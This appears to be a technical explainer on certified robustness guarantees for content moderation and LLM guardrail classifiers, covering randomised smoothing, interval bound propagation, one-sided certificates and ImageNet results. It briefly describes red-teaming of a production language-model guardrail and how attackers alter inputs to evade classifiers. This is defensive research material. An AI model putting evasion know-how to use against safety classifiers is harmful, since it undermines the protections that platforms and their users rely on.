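# Certified robustness guarantees for content moderation classifiers

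## What does a robustness certificate promise about a moderation classifier?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change a moderation classifier's decision about a given item. A moderation classifier is software that checks posts, images and messages against an online service's rules and flags those that appear to break them. Large services use classifiers for most of this sorting because they receive far more material than people could review. People who want to get banned material past a classifier add faint noise to a picture, misspell a slur or reword a request, and keep making changes until the classifier lets the item pass.

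Moderation software can go wrong by allowing banned content that has been altered, which is called evasion, or by flagging content that the rules allow, which is called a false alarm.

### Moderation systems in use in 2026

Some systems score content directly. OpenAI's classifier for developers, omni-moderation-latest, is based on the language model GPT-4o, according to the company's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. It takes text or images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as hate, self-harm or violence, along with a yes-or-no flag. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block, so the customer often chooses the threshold at which a score has consequences.

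A perceptual hash is a short code for an image, built so that similar-looking images get similar codes. The system compares the code of each upload with a list of codes for known banned images, without judging what the picture shows. According to Microsoft, PhotoDNA turns a picture into greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each square, and these numbers form the hash. *Perceptual hashing technology*, an explainer from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified version in which each part of the picture gets a single digit, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. The cloud version of PhotoDNA is only for identifying images of child exploitation, and Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* refers customers with other needs to a classifier. Meta released its counterpart, PDQ, to the public with Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching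 Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), partly so that firms could share hashes of material such as terrorist propaganda without sharing the material.

Guardrail classifiers screen the prompts that users send to a language model and the answers it returns. Anthropic runs them on Claude Fable 5. When one flags a biology request, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Meta's Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA hosts for developers, is a 12-billion-parameter model that labels text and images as safe or unsafe and lists the categories of rule that unsafe content breaks.

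Each of these systems in effect computes a number from the input, either a harm score or a distance between two hashes, and compares it with a threshold to reach a decision. The same definition of a certificate therefore applies to all of them.

### The definition

Let x be an input, f(x) the system's decision on it, and S(x) the perturbation set, meaning the collection of altered versions of x that the proof has to cover. A certificate for x is a proof that

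f(x') = f(x) for every x' in S(x).

The formula holds for one input and one fixed f, which includes the threshold. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that customers may have to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores. Each upgrade changes f, so a certificate for the old model does not carry over.

The proof is hard because it must cover every image in the perturbation set. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. If each coordinate may stay as it is or move up or down by one brightness level, out of the 256 that digital images store, the set can hold up to 3 to the power 150,528 images, far too many to run a classifier on. *SoK*, a survey of certification methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), instead treats the task as finding the smallest margin by which the original decision still wins anywhere in S(x). If that margin is positive,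 the decision holds everywhere in the set. For a flagged image, this means finding the lowest score that any permitted alteration could produce, or a provable lower bound on it, and checking that this number still exceeds the threshold.

Whoever writes the proof also chooses the set S(x), which is easier to do for images than for text. An image is a list of numbers, so a natural set is all images that differ from the original by less than a given amount. For text, one could include all versions that differ by up to three words, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since a single "not" may reverse a sentence. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) regard defining a workable and meaningful set for text as an open problem. They define their set over the numbers a guardrail classifier computes just before its final step, rather than over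 words.

### Size, radius and certified accuracy

Research on images commonly measures the size of an alteration in two ways, L2 and L-infinity. If someone changes a three-pixel greyscale image from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.53, 0.20 and 0.76, where 0 is black and 1 is white, the changes are 0.03, 0 and −0.04. The L2 size is the square root of the summed squares, √(0.0009 + 0 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The L-infinity size is the largest single change, 0.04. A limit on L-infinity size lets an attacker alter every pixel, but only by a small amount. A limit on L2 size caps the combined change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 size of 1.0 is enough to move one pixel value across its whole range, or ten by about 0.31 each, or a thousand by about 0.03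 each.

The certified radius of an input is the largest size of alteration for which its certificate holds. For a linear classifier, one can calculate it by hand. Suppose a classifier multiplies an image's three pixel values by 2, 1 and 2, adds the results, subtracts 2, and flags the image if the total is positive. An image with pixel values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 scores 1.0 + 0.2 + 1.6 − 2 = 0.8, so the classifier flags it. In L2 terms, the certified radius is the distance to the point where the score reaches zero, which is the score divided by the L2 size of the weights. That size is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the radius is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. In L-infinity terms, one divides by the sum of the weights, 5, and gets 0.16. Darkening every pixel by 0.16 lowers the score by exactly 0.8. Any smaller alteration leaves the image flagged, even if it comes from an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Neural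 networks are not linear, and researchers in the field spend most of their effort finding a substitute for this calculation.

A certified radius applies to a single input. To describe a whole classifier, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated value. Suppose a classifier gets four of five test images right, with certified L2 radii of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and gets the fifth wrong with a radius of 0.8. Its certified accuracy is 80% at radius 0, which is its ordinary accuracy, 40% at radius 0.25 and 20% at radius 0.5. The fifth image never counts because it is misclassified. A certified accuracy is meaningless unless its radius and measure of size (here L2) are stated, and it applies to live traffic only to the extent that the traffic resembles the test set.

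### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Operators usually support claims of robustness with red-teaming, in which they or people they hire try to get past the classifier and report how often they succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against a production guardrail for language models. No attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in the detail that an undefended model would give. This is good evidence about what capable people can find in that amount of time, but it cannot rule out an attack they missed. Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried". Cohen and colleagues list a series of defences that looked robust when their inventors tested them but that stronger attacks later broke.

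Red teaming can explore a much wider range of alterations than a certificate covers. A red team may rewrite a prompt completely, translate it or spread it over several turns, though it can test only a small sample of the possible changes. A certificate covers every member of its perturbation set but nothing outside it, and the set is usually small.

When an attack and a certificate use the same measure of size, together they give a range for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's decision. If an attack changes the decision on an image with an alteration of L2 size 0.9, and a certificate holds up to 0.3, that range is 0.3 to 0.9. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification this way, as upper and lower estimates of the same quantity.

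The lower estimate is trustworthy because certification methods are sound, meaning they never certify an input if some alteration in the set would change the decision. Methods that rely on random sampling are slightly weaker because they may issue a false certificate with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. This probability comes from the sampling, so an attacker cannot raise it by choosing a particular input.

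Most practical methods are also incomplete. When an incomplete method fails to certify an image, either a harmful alteration exists or the calculation was too loose to show that none does, and the result doesn't show which. Low certified accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is weak. Complete methods can determine whether a harmful alteration exists, but exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm for it that stays fast as the problem grows. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues found no exact method that had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). Li and colleagues note that unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, no fast approximation can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius on all networks.

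Two methods dominate the work on moderation. Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and interval bound propagation computes lower and upper limits for every value in the network, layer by layer. Both are sound, though randomised smoothing only up to its sampling error, and both are incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify an input that is robust.

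### One-sided certificates

The definition above requires flagged content to stay flagged and allowed content to stay allowed. Moderation may need only the first guarantee. A spammer wants the filter to read spam as ordinary mail and has no interest in the reverse. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) counts hate speech removal among the tasks with the same asymmetry, and defines a certificate for one "sensitive" class only. If f(x) is "flagged", then f(x') is "flagged" for every x' in S(x). The certificate guarantees nothing when f(x) is "allowed". An attacker therefore cannot evade the classifier by making small alterations to content that it flags in its original form.

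Giving up one side makes the proof easier. Pfrommer and colleagues build the score from a convex function, one that curves upward like a bowl, so that the flat plane touching it at any point lies on or below it everywhere. The plane is linear, and the hand calculation for the three-pixel image gives the distance at which the plane reaches zero. The true score is at least as high as the plane, so within that distance it remains positive and the input remains flagged. Written out, with g for the convex score and φ for a simple preprocessing step before it, the certified radius is

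r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) × ‖∇g(φ(x))‖*).

Here Lip(φ) is the largest factor by which the preprocessing can stretch a distance, ∇g is the slope of the score, and the starred bars measure the size of that slope using the dual of the norm chosen for the alteration (L2 for L2, the sum of absolute values for L-infinity). Computing the radius takes one evaluation of the network and its slope, with no sampling. The same reasoning fails for an allowed input, because a convex score may rise above zero sooner than its tangent plane does. The experiments show that the idea works on malware and small image benchmarks, but they did not include moderated content, so how it would perform on a real platform's material remains an open question.

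One-sided certificates create an incentive to over-flag, since a classifier that flags more also certifies more. In the toy example, adding 0.7 to every score increases the image's L2 radius from 0.27 to 0.5. Adding anything above 2 makes the classifier flag every possible image, even an all-black one, so the certificate holds for alterations of any size. For this reason, Pfrommer and colleagues report certified accuracy on the sensitive class alongside ordinary accuracy on the other class, and compare methods at the threshold where the two classes have equal ordinary accuracy. Operators face the same trade-off between catching more and raising more false alarms even without certificates. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false alarms as a safety margin. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut biology-related hand-offs by about 85% in the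 company's tests.

*CERTPHASH* (Yang, Liu and colleagues) also considers attackers who alter a harmless picture until its hash matches one on the banned list, which researchers call a collision. Enough collisions could get legitimate content removed or flood the system with false alarms. Let D be the distance between two hashes and Δ the largest distance that still counts as a match. Protection against evasion means that D between a banned image and every permitted alteration of it stays at or below Δ. Protection against collision means that D between a banned image and every permitted alteration of an unrelated image stays above Δ. A certificate for an allowed decision can also rule out some evasion. If every image within a distance of 0.3 from an upload is also allowed, the upload cannot be a flagged image that somebody changed by less than 0.3.

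### Constant does not mean correct

A certificate proves that a classifier's decision will stay the same under small changes to the input, not that the decision is correct. If a classifier misses a banned image, a two-sided certificate for that image proves that the classifier will keep missing it under small changes. A program that allows everything has an unlimited certified radius on every input. Some formal definitions obscure this distinction by requiring the decision to be correct. Under the definition Li and colleagues use, for example, a wrong decision can never be certified. That requirement works on a test set, where somebody has labelled each item, but the operator has no label for a new upload and can prove only that the decision will stay the same under small changes.

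Researchers disagree about how much such a guarantee is worth. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for alterations of bounded size as a minimal requirement in security-critical uses, and as a way out of the cycle of new attacks and new defences. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk through the expectations it raises. The two positions are compatible if a certificate is treated as only a minimal requirement. A classifier that reverses its decision over invisible noise offers poor protection, but an operator who knows only that a decision is certified to radius 0.5 still does not know how much unaltered banned material the classifier misses.

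## How does randomised smoothing certify a radius, and how large are the radii?

In randomised smoothing, an operator runs an existing moderation model, the base classifier, on thousands of copies of an image, each with fresh random noise on every pixel, and takes a majority vote of the results. The method does not require analysing the network's internals. Researchers call the voting system the smoothed classifier. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the operator has to run the vote in production. The base classifier on its own may be as easy to fool as before.

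The method adds Gaussian noise, which changes each coordinate by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.5 makes a photograph look like bad television reception. Over the 150,528 coordinates of a full-size colour image, this noise has an L2 size of about 194, while the alterations that the certificate covers have an L2 size of about 1. Cohen and colleagues offer the intuition that the large random change drowns out the small deliberate one.

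Their theorem makes the intuition exact. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning decision on a noisy copy of the image x. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier makes the same decision on every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With a noise level of 0.5, the radius is 0.13 if 60% of an image's noisy copies get the same label, and 1.16 if 99% do. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p.

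### Why a half-space is the worst case

Suppose an attacker changes the image from x to x + δ. We know only that the base classifier flags a share p of the noisy copies of x. How small could the flagged share be among the noisy copies of x + δ?

The noisy copies of the two images form two overlapping clouds of the same shape, with centres a distance ‖δ‖ apart. At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

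exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the alteration. Moving sideways leaves it unchanged.

The most harmful base classifier consistent with p flags a region that holds a share p of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. The ratio gives the amount of second cloud per unit of first cloud at each point, and it is lowest at the points furthest back, on the side away from the alteration. The worst classifier therefore flags points from the back forwards until they hold a share p of the first cloud. The flagged region is then a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other region with the same p replaces some of these points with points that have a higher ratio, so it holds more of the second cloud. This argument is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which dates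 from 1933 and originally concerned the best test between two hypotheses.

The rest is arithmetic on a line. Measured along δ, the first cloud is a bell curve around zero, and the half-space takes in everything up to σΦ⁻¹(p). The centre of the second cloud lies ‖δ‖ further along, so the half-space holds a share of it equal to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every base classifier with the same p keeps at least this share, so the theorem follows.

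The proof uses no property of the base classifier except p, so the method works for networks of any size and design. But Cohen and colleagues prove that any alteration larger than R would overturn the vote of some base classifier with the same p. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about the base classifier than its vote share.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true radius. The three-pixel classifier of the previous section had weights 2, 1 and 2, a score of 0.8 and an L2 radius of 0.27. Noise of level 0.5 shifts its score by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it flags a share Φ(0.8/1.5) = 0.70 of the noisy copies. From this share alone, the theorem gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.27. A neural network's decision boundary is usually curved, so the true radius of its smoothed version may be larger than the certified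 one.

### Counting votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certification algorithm estimates it from a sample.

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and note the most common decision.
2. Draw a new batch of n copies, typically 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many receive that decision.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p, meaning a value that exceeds the true p with a probability of at most α, typically 0.001.
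4. If the bound is above one half, return the decision and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses a new batch because the class that wins a small batch may owe part of its lead to chance, and reusing the same votes would bias the estimate of p upward. The usual bound in step 3, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the smallest p for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is α. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.987 rather than 0.99, which gives a radius of 1.106 at a noise level of 0.5. With 99,000 of 100,000, the radius would be 1.145, so ten times the computation adds only 0.039 for an image like this one. If p were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163.

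It buys more when the copies are nearly unanimous, because the sample count puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose that all n copies agree. If the true p were below α^(1/n), a unanimous result would have had a probability below α, so α^(1/n) is the best lower bound available. The largest radius that the algorithm can return is therefore σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, this comes to:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
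|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ would take about 24 million. With 10,000 copies, even a program that flags every image is certified only to 3.2σ, although its true radius is unlimited. At a noise level of 0.5 that is 1.6, so a certified accuracy of zero at radius 2.0 may be due to the sample size alone.

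Moderation platforms need a policy for items on which the classifier abstains. Cohen and colleagues also give a faster routine that returns a decision without a radius, but they note that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may push the vote so close to even that the routine abstains. If the platform lets such items through, the attacker has succeeded without changing the decision of the ideal smoothed classifier. If the platform holds them back, it will also hold back some ordinary users' posts. The routine abstained on 12% of unaltered photographs with 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

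### Certificates for a moderation threshold

A majority vote is a natural rule for telling cats from dogs, but a platform may want to flag an image when far fewer than half of its noisy copies look banned. Let the system flag an item when the base classifier flags more than a share t of the copies. The half-space argument carries over unchanged. After an alteration of size r, the share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and the item stays flagged as long as this exceeds t. Solving for r gives

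R = σ × ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t) ),

the formula that Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, apply to "unsafe" decisions. At t = 0.5 the second term is zero and the original theorem returns.

If the noise level is 0.5 and the base classifier flags 99% of a banned image's noisy copies, the radius at a threshold of t = 0.5 is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. At t = 0.1, it is 0.5 × (2.33 + 1.28) = 1.80. Lowering the threshold adds 0.64 to the radius protected against evasion, without changing the model.

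Lowering the threshold shrinks the radius for harmless images. An attacker tries to raise an allowed item's share above t, so its radius is σ × (Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(p)). A harmless image with p = 0.01 has a radius of 1.16 at t = 0.5 but only 0.52 at t = 0.1. The harmful image's radius grows by the same 0.64, and the two radii add up to 2.33 whatever the threshold. At t = 0.1, the system also flags harmless images with a share between 0.1 and 0.5, even without an attack.

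The share t is separate from the score threshold that a platform sets for a single run of its model, but the two can be merged. Cohen and colleagues cite a more general result for any model whose output lies between 0 and 1. If the score is averaged over noisy copies, Φ⁻¹ of the average can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of L2 distance. The formula above then applies with p as the average noisy score and t as the score threshold. With σ = 0.5, an image with an average violence score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8 would have a radius of 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.84) = 0.22. Large radii from this version require average scores far above the threshold.

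Delattre and colleagues use a very low threshold, t = 0.000046, to smooth LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier that reads an image and a text together with a written policy. When they add noise to the image only, the average certified image radius is 3.99 over 100 examples, which they selected because at least one of the compared methods could certify them. Much of that radius comes from the threshold. Φ⁻¹(0.000046) is −3.91, so the threshold contributes 3.91 to the radius at a noise level of 1.0, one of the two they use.

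They call such a low threshold conservative because an attacker must get the flagged share below 0.0046% to break the certificate. This is true for evasion, but the low threshold also makes false alarms more likely, because four flagged copies out of 10,000 are enough to establish, at their failure probability of 1%, that an item is over the threshold. The base classifier would therefore have to raise almost no false alarms under heavy noise. They checked that noise alone did not cause "unsafe" decisions on their examples, but a platform would need to run the same check on a large sample of its harmless traffic before using such a threshold.

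### Removing the noise before classification

Randomised smoothing needs a base classifier that recognises images under heavy noise. Ordinary classifiers do this badly because their training data contains no such images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object categories. At noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the smoothed classifiers reached a standard accuracy of 67%, 57% and 44% respectively. Each noise level needed its own training run, which is a drawback for a company that already runs an expensive moderation model.

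*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) proposed placing a specially trained denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can count as the base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, 2022) then found that even the denoiser needed no special training. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures.

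A diffusion model uses a schedule of steps that runs from a clean image to pure noise. Its input at step t is the image multiplied by √α_t, plus noise with variance 1 − α_t. Randomised smoothing adds noise with variance σ² without scaling the image. To match the two, Carlini and colleagues find the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ² and multiply the noisy copy by √α_t. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step, and a standard classifier labels the result. Image generators usually take hundreds of small steps, but here a single step took less compute and was more accurate. Carlini and colleagues suspect that repeated steps destroy information, because each adds a little new noise and the model has to fill in the details that the noise hides.

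On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, this method reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, compared with about 57% for the best earlier methods. Ordinary accuracy at the lowest noise level rose to 82.8%. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0, the method's certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an older method that trained its classifiers to handle noise.

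### Current results on ImageNet

The weakness at large radii has a simple source. With the scaling above, the denoised image equals

original + σ × (true noise − estimated noise),

so the noise level multiplies whatever error the diffusion model makes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to cope with this error. For each training image they draw noise, adjust it one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. The classifier thus practises on unusually bad reconstructions, while the diffusion model stays as it is.

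The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at five L2 radii. Each row takes the best noise level for each radius.

| Work | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 500 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

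The last row is based on 100 test images, so its 95% sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way. The 74% could be anywhere from 65% to 83%, which includes the 71.1% from 2022, and the 29% at radius 3.0 could be anywhere from 20% to 38%. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested a version of the 2022 method with an ordinarily fine-tuned classifier. Their own method did better at every radius, but by at most seven images. It is probably an improvement, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

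No single classifier achieves the whole row, either, so an operator has to choose between two noise levels. The figures up to radius 1.5 come from a noise level of 0.5, which certifies nothing at radius 2.0 because its radius cannot exceed 1.6 with 10,000 copies. The figures from radius 2.0 upwards come from a noise level of 1.0, which lowers ordinary accuracy from 79% to 68% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 74% to 60%.

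The cap also matters at large radii. To certify a radius of 3.0 at noise level 1.0, no more than three of the 10,000 noisy copies can get a different label from the rest. With 100,000 copies, about 100 could, which is about three times the rate, so some of the images that fail at 3.0 may fail because too few copies were sampled.

An older method, DensePure (2022), has slightly higher reported figures at two of these radii. It runs the full sequence of denoising steps several times on each noisy copy and takes a vote among the results. A comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists it at 67.0% for radius 1.0 and 42.2% for radius 2.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues' figures are 64% and 40%, and the differences are well within sampling error.

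Whether the extra denoising helps seems to depend on the noise level. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reran DensePure and the 2022 method on 250 ImageNet photographs and compared them with a new design. The new design repeatedly steers the denoiser back towards the input image and accounts for this in its proof. The paper reports certified accuracy only at radius 0, which is the share of images the system classifies correctly without abstaining. At noise level 1.0, the simple 2022 method had the highest accuracy, 62.0%. At 2.0, it scored 26.8%, compared with 31.2% for DensePure and 32.0% for the new design. The paper explains the pattern as a trade of fidelity for detail, since at high noise a blurred dog may be restored as a sharp cat.

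Changing the shape of the noise also helps mainly at large radii. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses different noise levels for different pixels. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy ranges from slightly worse to slightly better than the best baseline at small radii, and is roughly double the baseline's at the largest radius. The baseline certifies few images at such radii, so doubling its accuracy may add only a small number.

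These results are for object recognition, and the numbers could be higher or lower for moderation. A flag-or-allow decision has only one alternative outcome, while an ImageNet classification has 999. But a policy violation may depend on a small detail, such as a symbol on a sleeve, that heavy noise erases. The radii are also small in absolute terms. An L2 change of 3.0 spread evenly over a full-size colour image changes each coordinate by about two of the 256 brightness levels.

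### A noise level for each image

Low noise suits small radii and high noise suits large ones, which is a reason to let the system choose a noise level for each image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured how the certified radius of individual images changes with the noise level and found that the best level varies considerably between images.

Simply choosing σ based on the image breaks the proof, because an attacker's alteration may change the choice, and a certificate calculated at one noise level does not apply to a vote at another. Earlier methods avoided this problem either by storing the regions they had already certified, which made each result depend on earlier images, or by letting σ vary only very slowly.

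Sun and colleagues certify the choice of noise level as well. A small network chooses a level, such as 0.5 or 1.0, by majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Because this vote is a smoothed classifier, the standard algorithm gives a radius R₁ within which the chosen level cannot change. The main classifier then votes on copies with that level of noise, which gives a second radius R₂. An alteration smaller than both radii changes neither the noise level nor the decision, so the final radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂. Each vote gets half of the permitted failure probability, which with 100,000 copies reduces a radius of 2.2900 only to 2.2877.

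Their ImageNet results, again in per cent, compare this system with two ordinary smoothed classifiers that use a diffusion denoiser, and with Multiscale, an earlier method that picks the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

| System | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level 0.5 for all images | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Noise level 1.0 for all images | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
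| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These gains are relative; in percentage points they are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8. At radius 2.0 the new system is 8.2 points behind Multiscale. At every radius in the table, one of the two systems with a fixed noise level beats the new system, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier and the fixed-level systems use it unmodified. The method gives reasonable results across the whole range with a single system, but a platform that knows which radius it cares about would do better with a fixed noise level.

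The additional vote also requires more computation. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories, certifying one image with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1 on a single graphics card. Before training the network that picks the noise level for ImageNet, Sun and colleagues had to find the best level for each training image, which took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

### Certifying with fewer copies

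Much of the newest work tries to speed up certification while leaving the radii roughly unchanged. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify ImageNet's 50,000 test images, at up to 100,000 copies each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card, or nearly two minutes per image. It trains a second network to predict the votes, then uses a separate set of images to correct the predictions so that the resulting radii hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. The Gaussian mixture method mentioned above works with the internal representations of a pretrained model and runs 9 to 12 times as fast as systems with a diffusion denoiser.

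The method that saves the most computation gives a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate for each image with a quick test, such as whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a cut-off. They use a sample of unlabelled images to set the cut-off so that the rate at which the test approves a decision changed by an attacker is at most 5%, on average over future images. On ImageNet, at the very small radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70% of images, whether or not they were correctly classified. The quick test approved 56% with 51 copies, 50 of which were used to make the decision itself. A combined version, which runs the full certificate whenever the quick test fails, approved 72% with an average of 829 copies.

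An average guarantee is a serious problem for moderation because, as Zargarbashi and colleagues state, it does not hold for any particular input, class or subgroup. If 1% of uploads are banned images, attackers could get every one of them past the classifier, the test could accept every result, and the error rate over all uploads would still be only 1%, within the promised 5%. An operator could set the cut-off using only banned images, but the guarantee would then cover only new banned images that resemble that sample, and the people who make them have a strong incentive to make them different.

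## How do interval bounds certify a radius, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Unlike randomised smoothing, interval bound propagation (IBP) uses the network's internals. It passes the range of possible values for each pixel through the layers to compute a lower bound on the final score. It uses no random sampling, so the proof has no failure probability.

IBP suits alterations measured by L-infinity size, which let every pixel change by up to ε. Each pixel then has a range of possible values, and together the ranges form a box centred on the original image. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, pass the box through the network as follows.

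1. Give each input value a centre, which is its original value, and a radius of ε.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and biases b, compute the new centre as W × centre + b and the new radius as |W| × radius, where |W| is the weights without their minus signs. The signs drop out because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction does more harm.
3. At a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, apply the function to both limits. A range from −0.1 to 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5.
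4. At the last layer, compare the lower limit of the score with the threshold. If the network has a score for each of several categories, check that the correct category's score minus each of the others stays positive.

The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and a two-layer network computes

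a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = a − b − 0.5.

The network flags an image if the score is positive. Here a is 1.0 and b is 0.2, so the score is 0.3. The table gives the ranges that IBP computes for two radii.

| Value | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| a | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| b | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
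| score | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The lower limit on the score is 0.3 − 4ε, so IBP certifies any radius below 0.075. At ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.1, which is positive and certifies the image. At ε = 0.1 the limit is −0.1, so IBP can't certify the image.

The true radius is twice as large. The score equals x₂ plus the smaller of x₁ and x₂, minus 0.5, so it is lowest when both pixels take their darkest values in the box. That minimum is 0.3 − 2ε, which is positive for ε below 0.15.

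IBP loses precision in the final subtraction. Its limit of −0.1 combines the lowest a, 0.8, with the highest b, 0.4. a is 0.8 only if x₁ is 0.5, and b is 0.4 only if x₁ is 0.7, so no image has both values. IBP combines them anyway because an interval does not record which pixels a value came from. In a deep network, each layer adds to the error. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods for certifiable networks, states that the error grows exponentially with depth.

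### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

Verifiers of the CROWN family keep that record by computing two linear functions of the pixels for each value in the network, one that stays below the value and one that stays above it. In the example at ε = 0.1, neither ReLU changes its input, so the x₁ terms cancel and a − b is exactly 2x₂. The computed lower limit therefore equals the true minimum, 0.1.

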